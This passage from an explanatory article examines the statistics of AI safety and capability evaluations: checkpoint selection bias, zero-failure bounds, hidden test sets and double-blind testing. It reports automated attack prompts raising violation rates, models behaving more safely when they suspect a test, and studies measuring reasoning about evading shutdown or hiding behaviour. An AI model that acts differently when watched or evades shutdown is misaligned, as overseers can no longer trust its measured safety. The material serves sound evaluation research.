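- where readers can find every checkpoint's score and the results on each problem. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, the same average gain can come from small improvements on most tasks or from large gains on some that outweigh losses on others.

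## Do these protocols work for safety and capability evaluations?

A capability evaluation measures how well a model can perform a task, such as solving competition problems. A safety evaluation measures how often a model does something harmful, such as explaining how to build a weapon. The guarantees for sample splitting, the Ladder and the one-bit rule assume that test items are independent draws from a stable source, that developers learn about the items only through the scores they receive, and that the score is an average of numbers between 0 and 1. Mathematics tests come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, at least when the problems are private, but safety tests often break at least one.

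### Where the test items come from

Contest organisers write each year's exam without looking at any particular model, so the problems stay fairly similar from year to year, though their difficulty may drift. But people who attack a model change their prompts when it refuses.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark sends chatbots prompts in 12 hazard categories and counts the responses that violate its rules. In a side study, the company PRISM Eval used an automated search to improve its attack prompts, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A failure rate measured on fixed prompts can therefore be accurate for new prompts by the same writers but far too low for a determined attacker. AILuminate's prompts imitate naive users and users with a basic grasp of AI safety,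 but not expert attackers.

The source also changes when maintainers update a test. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) describes a plan to retire prompts when data show that they no longer separate good systems from bad ones. This keeps the benchmark useful, but removing prompts that nearly every model handles safely raises measured failure rates, so a fixed pass mark becomes stricter without anyone deciding that it should. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) warns that its safety results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because the company has improved its evaluations.

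### How developers learn about hidden items

Information about a test set can leak through its prompts as well as through scores. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, an evaluator normally has to send the prompts there and trust the developer not to keep them.

Safety reports also tend to include transcripts, because readers want to see what a failure looked like. Each transcript reveals a test item, and a developer can train the model to handle that item without fixing the underlying problem. An evaluator who publishes a transcript should replace that item in the holdout. This problem matters less for capability tests, where reporting a percentage is often enough.

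### Choosing the model with the fewest failures

A failure rate is an average of zeros and ones, so the theory applies to it, but here the developer wants a low score. If a team picks the checkpoint with the fewest observed failures, that checkpoint probably did well partly by chance, and the published failure rate will be too low.

The winner's curse formula works in reverse. For K equally safe checkpoints, the lowest score is too low by about s × g(K). With n trials and a true failure rate p, s is about √(p/n) when p is small, so the understatement as a share of the true rate is roughly

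g(K) / √(np).

Here, np is the expected number of failures in one test. The smaller it is, the more misleading the lowest failure count becomes. The table covers 20 equally safe checkpoints with 1,000 independent trials each, and uses exact probabilities instead of this approximation.

| True failure rate | Failures expected per checkpoint | Average of the lowest observed rate | Chance that at least one checkpoint shows no failures |
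|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 3.8% | almost none |
| 1% | 10 | 0.46% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.14% | 12.5% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 0.04% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 0 | over 99.9% |

If the true failure rate is 5%, selection makes the chosen checkpoint's measured rate about a quarter lower than its true rate. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chosen checkpoint looks three to four times as safe as it is. The effect is smaller if all the checkpoints answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones.

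A team may want to know whether any attack works or how bad the worst response is, and an average doesn't show either. Other safety results are ratios. AILuminate bases its middle grades on a system's violation rate divided by that of a reference system, and a ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good". Suppose the reference rate in one hazard category is 1%, and a system with the same true rate answers 1,000 prompts. It has about a 7% chance of producing five or fewer violations and earning "Very Good" by luck. If a developer could submit 20 such systems and publish the best result, the chance of at least one earning that grade would be about 75%.

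### Zero failures in 1,000 trials

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the probability of no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^1000. This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of no failures, so 0.3% is the 95% upper limit.

If a team chooses a model in advance and it has no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. That limit is too low if the team instead picks the best of 20 models, because if all 20 had a failure rate of 0.3%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one had no failures. Dividing the 5% chance of error among the 20 models gives (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05/20, where p is the new upper limit. Solving for p gives 0.6%.

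The general guarantees in the previous sections are of little use at such low failure rates because they allow an additive error. For one fixed model and 1,000 trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points in either direction, so a team that saw no failures could claim only that its model fails less than about 4% of the time. Under the one-bit rule, with 50 submissions and seven improvements, the margin is 10.5 points. Using exact binomial probabilities in the same counting argument lowers the rule's upper limit after zero failures to 2.1%, which is still seven times the limit for a model fixed in advance. A differentially private holdout might add a percentage point of random noise to every score, which would hide a failure rate of 0.1%.

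The trials must also be independent. AILuminate's suppliers could write some prompts as variants of a "seed" prompt. If 1,000 prompts came from only 100 seeds, and a model failed on either all variants of a seed or none, zero failures would give an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%.

Confirming a low violation rate takes a lot of data. AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", allows violations in at most 0.1% of responses, which is 12 out of 12,000 overall or 1 out of 1,000 in a single hazard category. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 0.16% for a system with 12 violations in the full set, and 0.47% for one with a single violation in 1,000 responses. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 0.1%, a system would need six or fewer violations in the full set.

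Errors by the judge, a group of language models that decides which responses violate the rules, can matter even more. Ghosh and colleagues regard its mistakes as the largest source of error seen so far. MLCommons tuned the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it flags many harmless responses. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 200, a perfectly safe system would appear to break the rules 0.5% of the time and miss the top grade, even if the test used more prompts.

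### A pass or fail from an outside evaluator

Limited feedback suits many safety decisions because they need only a yes or no, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose an outside evaluator holds the prompts, allows up to R submissions, and reports only whether each one passed. A submission passes if it has no failures, and the process ends at the first pass.

Whenever the developer prepares another submission, every earlier answer must have been "fail". The answers can therefore lead to only one series of R models, and the guarantee has to cover only R possibilities, however much the developer changes the model between attempts. After a pass, the upper limit on the failure rate solves

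(1 − p)^n = 0.05 / R.

| Submissions allowed | Upper limit after no failures in 1,000 trials | Trials needed for an upper limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 2,995 |
| 5 | 0.46% | 4,603 |
| 20 | 0.60% | 5,989 |
| 100 | 0.76% | 7,598 |

Going from one submission to 20 only doubles the number of trials. The evaluator must set R and the pass mark beforehand. If the developer keeps submitting after a pass, the number of possible histories grows as it does under the one-bit rule.

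Requiring zero failures will reject many good models, though. In a test of 1,000 trials, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of failing at least once, and a model with a rate of 0.03% would still fail at least once about a quarter of the time. Allowing a few failures in a longer test makes these rejections less likely but requires more prompts.

Under this rule, developers don't see the score or the details they need to repair a model. They can't tell from a "fail" whether it gave dangerous medical advice or helped someone write a threat. The obvious remedy is a second set of prompts from the same source that developers can study freely. If the evaluator gives developers failed items from the holdout, it should replace those items with new ones.

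A report by category reveals much more than a pass or fail. AILuminate gives one of five grades in each of 12 categories, which allows 5¹², or about 244 million, different reports. In the worst case, a developer could respond to each possible report with a different model. If the next model then had no failures in 1,000 trials on the same prompts, that would guarantee only a failure rate below 2.2%. With 12,000 trials, the limit would be about 0.2%. Real developers are unlikely to exploit a report so thoroughly, but Allouah and Duchi found the same weakness in leaderboards with many criteria.

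### Private and hidden test sets

AILuminate already has separate practice and official prompt sets, which MLCommons drew at random from the same pool, with 12,000 prompts in each. Developers can obtain the whole practice set, but the official set is confidential. This is a sample split, so tuning on the practice prompts doesn't bias the official result. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate in to check for overfitting.

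Using separate prompts for the practice and official tests protects against scores that depend on the particular prompts, but not against a model that has learned to exploit the judge's errors. According to MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, one version of the practice test uses the same private judge as the official test. A developer who tunes against that version could learn which phrasings the judge wrongly accepts, and those phrasings would raise the official score too. The guidelines also forbid anyone to publish practice results. This stops developers from advertising a tuned score, but it also prevents readers from comparing practice and official scores, which would be the simplest public check for overfitting.

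MLCommons expects its AILuminate benchmark to stop being useful eventually. AILuminate scores 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, while the median for the 26 benchmarks BenchRisk covers is 5.

ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, has public, semi-private and fully private tasks. Anyone can use the public tasks. The semi-private ones are sent to commercial models through their providers' servers, and only a very small number of trusted parties can see the fully private ones. Providers must agree not to retain any data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that semi-private tasks may still leak, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. Its policy describes the tests as "Not a Development Tool" but sets no limit on how many versions of a model a developer may have tested.

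ARC Prize runs each test once and doesn't average over runs, although it often tests a model at several reasoning levels. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). If those tasks were drawn at random, the score of a system with 50% accuracy would have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. ARC Prize verifies a submission from the public only if its scores on the public and semi-private sets are within 3 points of each other. If both sets had 120 randomly drawn tasks, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and a system that had not overfitted would fail this check about 64% of the time. ARC Prize has matched the difficulty of the two sets, which should reduce the problem, but a gap of 4 or 5 points is still weak evidence of overfitting.

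The contest itself is safer because it uses separate test sets for feedback and final ranking, like the public and private scores on Kaggle. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* for 2026, entrants see standings from the semi-private set during the contest, but their scores on the private set decide the winners.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is less independent. Epoch disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the original 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Replying to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

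A promise not to train on the problems addresses contamination, but a company could keep that promise and still choose a checkpoint by its FrontierMath score. Withholding the solutions to 50 problems makes this harder, but less so as models improve, because a company whose models can solve the problems can write its own answer key.

By November 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed 338 problems, of which 12 were public, and OpenAI still had exclusive access to some of the others. The hardest tier has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. A revision in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Keeping problems private may make such errors last longer, because outsiders can't check the problems.

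Epoch AI also runs models repeatedly on the same problems. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combines 127 of these runs to count the problems solved at least once. Repeated runs of finished models don't inflate scores unless a developer uses the results to choose its next model.

### Testing without showing the prompts

A pilot in 2026 tried to remove the need to trust a model's developer with the prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that evaluators had previously relied on contracts and on promises not to log their prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the alternative:

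1. One party rents a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that the cloud company can't read it.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its software. Both parties check it before sending anything.
3. The developer uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts. Each can hide parts of its code.
4. Both parties approve the computation. The enclave runs it and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on.

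OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, supplied AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, and its staff judged the outputs. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

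The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open-source code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that ran. Google also provided the cloud and the service that verified the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits and plan to reduce them. Their report describes the procedure but gives no safety scores.

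An enclave, like any hidden test set, doesn't stop a developer from testing 20 checkpoints and publishing the lowest failure rate. But the parties choose who receives the results, so they could set the system to send the developer only a pass or fail.

| Arrangement | Who can see the items | Who sees the results | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, semi-private | ARC Prize; providers process them but must not keep them | The public | One run per model and reasoning level; throughout the contest |
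| ARC-AGI, private | A few trusted parties | The public | At the end of the contest |
| FrontierMath | Epoch; OpenAI for a subset | The public; OpenAI can also test its own models on its subset | Repeated runs |
| AILuminate, practice | Developers | Developers, who may not publish them | Repeatedly during tuning |
| AILuminate, official | MLCommons; providers process them | The public, as grades | When MLCommons runs the official test |
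| Double-blind pilot | The evaluator | The evaluator | One pilot for each evaluator |

### Developers' own tests

Developers run most safety tests themselves, often while they are still training the model. Google's guidance for developers distinguishes development evaluations from assurance evaluations. Development evaluations run throughout training and show whether the model is meeting its launch criteria, so they serve as validation sets. A group outside the model team runs assurance evaluations, usually at major milestones, and gives the team only "high-level insights". The Gemini 3.5 Flash card describes a similar rule for its human red teams, who look for failures by hand.

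This is a sensible form of limited feedback, but "high-level" feedback can reveal a little or a lot. A finding such as "the model gives too much detail about poisons" could be more useful for tuning than a numerical score, and no formula can determine how many such findings can be shared before the test set becomes unreliable. A system card could help readers judge by stating how many versions the outside group tested and what it told the developers each time.

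Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes testing the final release candidate and several snapshots from during training, some with safety training and some without. These tests look for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, so a high score is worrying. If a company acts on the highest score from any snapshot, luck makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. Picking the snapshot with the highest refusal rate on harmful requests would make the model look safer than it is.

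After Anthropic published its Claude 4 system card in 2025, an outside critic objected that if a company keeps training until a model passes most of its alignment tests, the released model will pass them whether or not it behaves well elsewhere. A researcher who helped write the alignment assessment replied that the team had mostly searched for new failures instead of scoring the model on fixed test sets, and had not iterated very hard against the results. The researcher agreed that training until the best search finds no failures would create many of the same problems.

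The critic proposed keeping some tests for the final checkpoint only, but pointed out that if the model fails and the company fixes it, those tests have begun to guide training. A company can handle this by deciding beforehand how many attempts it will allow, as in the pass-or-fail rule, or by writing new tests after each failure.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and a private holdout doesn't prevent this. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK's AI Security Institute studied this effect in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. In about 3% to 6% of answers on safety benchmarks, models wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. They refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers.

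Even at the top of both ranges, this would change the overall refusal rate by about 1.1 points. That is small for a model that complies with a third of harmful requests, but it is several times larger than a failure rate of 0.3%. The figures also exclude any cases in which a model recognized the test but did not write that it had.

New prompts in the same style don't solve the problem, because the model would recognize them as tests too. Selecting the checkpoint with the fewest failures could make the problem worse, because that checkpoint may simply be the one that recognizes tests most often.

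### Two studies of OLMo 3 checkpoints

OLMo 3 is a family of open models with public checkpoints from every stage of training, so outsiders can measure how safety changes along the way. In one analysis, researchers gave many of these checkpoints the same 444 harmful prompts and collected eight answers to each. Across ten RLVR checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, the share of answers that mentioned a possible test rose by about half on average.

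Reusing the prompts did no harm here because the researchers reported every checkpoint and nobody used the scores to choose or change a model. It also made the comparison more precise. Reuse would have been a problem if a developer had selected the checkpoint with the fewest mentions for release and then cited the same 444 prompts as evidence that its model rarely recognizes tests.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) scored 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model on 76 fixed tasks. The tasks check for reasoning that could help a system keep or gain power, such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The rate of such reasoning was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.1% at step 200 of RLVR and 11.8% in the final model.

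The comparison between the fine-tuned model and the final one is sound, because OLMo's developers, not these scores, determined both endpoints. The final model stopped showing such reasoning on 13 tasks and started on 3. A two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.02. (For their own tests on the continuous scores, Alparslan and colleagues report slightly different p-values in the abstract and the main text, all between 0.009 and 0.03.)

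The peak at step 200 is less certain, because it is the highest of many scores. It is 8.6 points above the 37.4% average of the eleven checkpoints from the preference-training stage to step 600. If all eleven were equally prone to such reasoning and any two disagreed on a third of the tasks, the highest would still exceed the average by about 7 points. The two language models that judged the answers also agreed on only 55% of tasks at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. The later decline is much larger than these fluctuations, but Alparslan and colleagues test it with a regression whose turning point is step 200, the highest point in the same data.

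A developer could use this measurement to choose which late checkpoint to release, taking the one that scored lowest. The last four scored 22.4%, 18.4%, 17.1% and 11.8%. If all four had the same true rate and any two had different results on a fifth of the tasks, the lowest score would understate that rate by about 3.7 points on average. The developer could still use the 76 tasks to choose a checkpoint, but would need other tasks to measure the rate it reports for that checkpoint.
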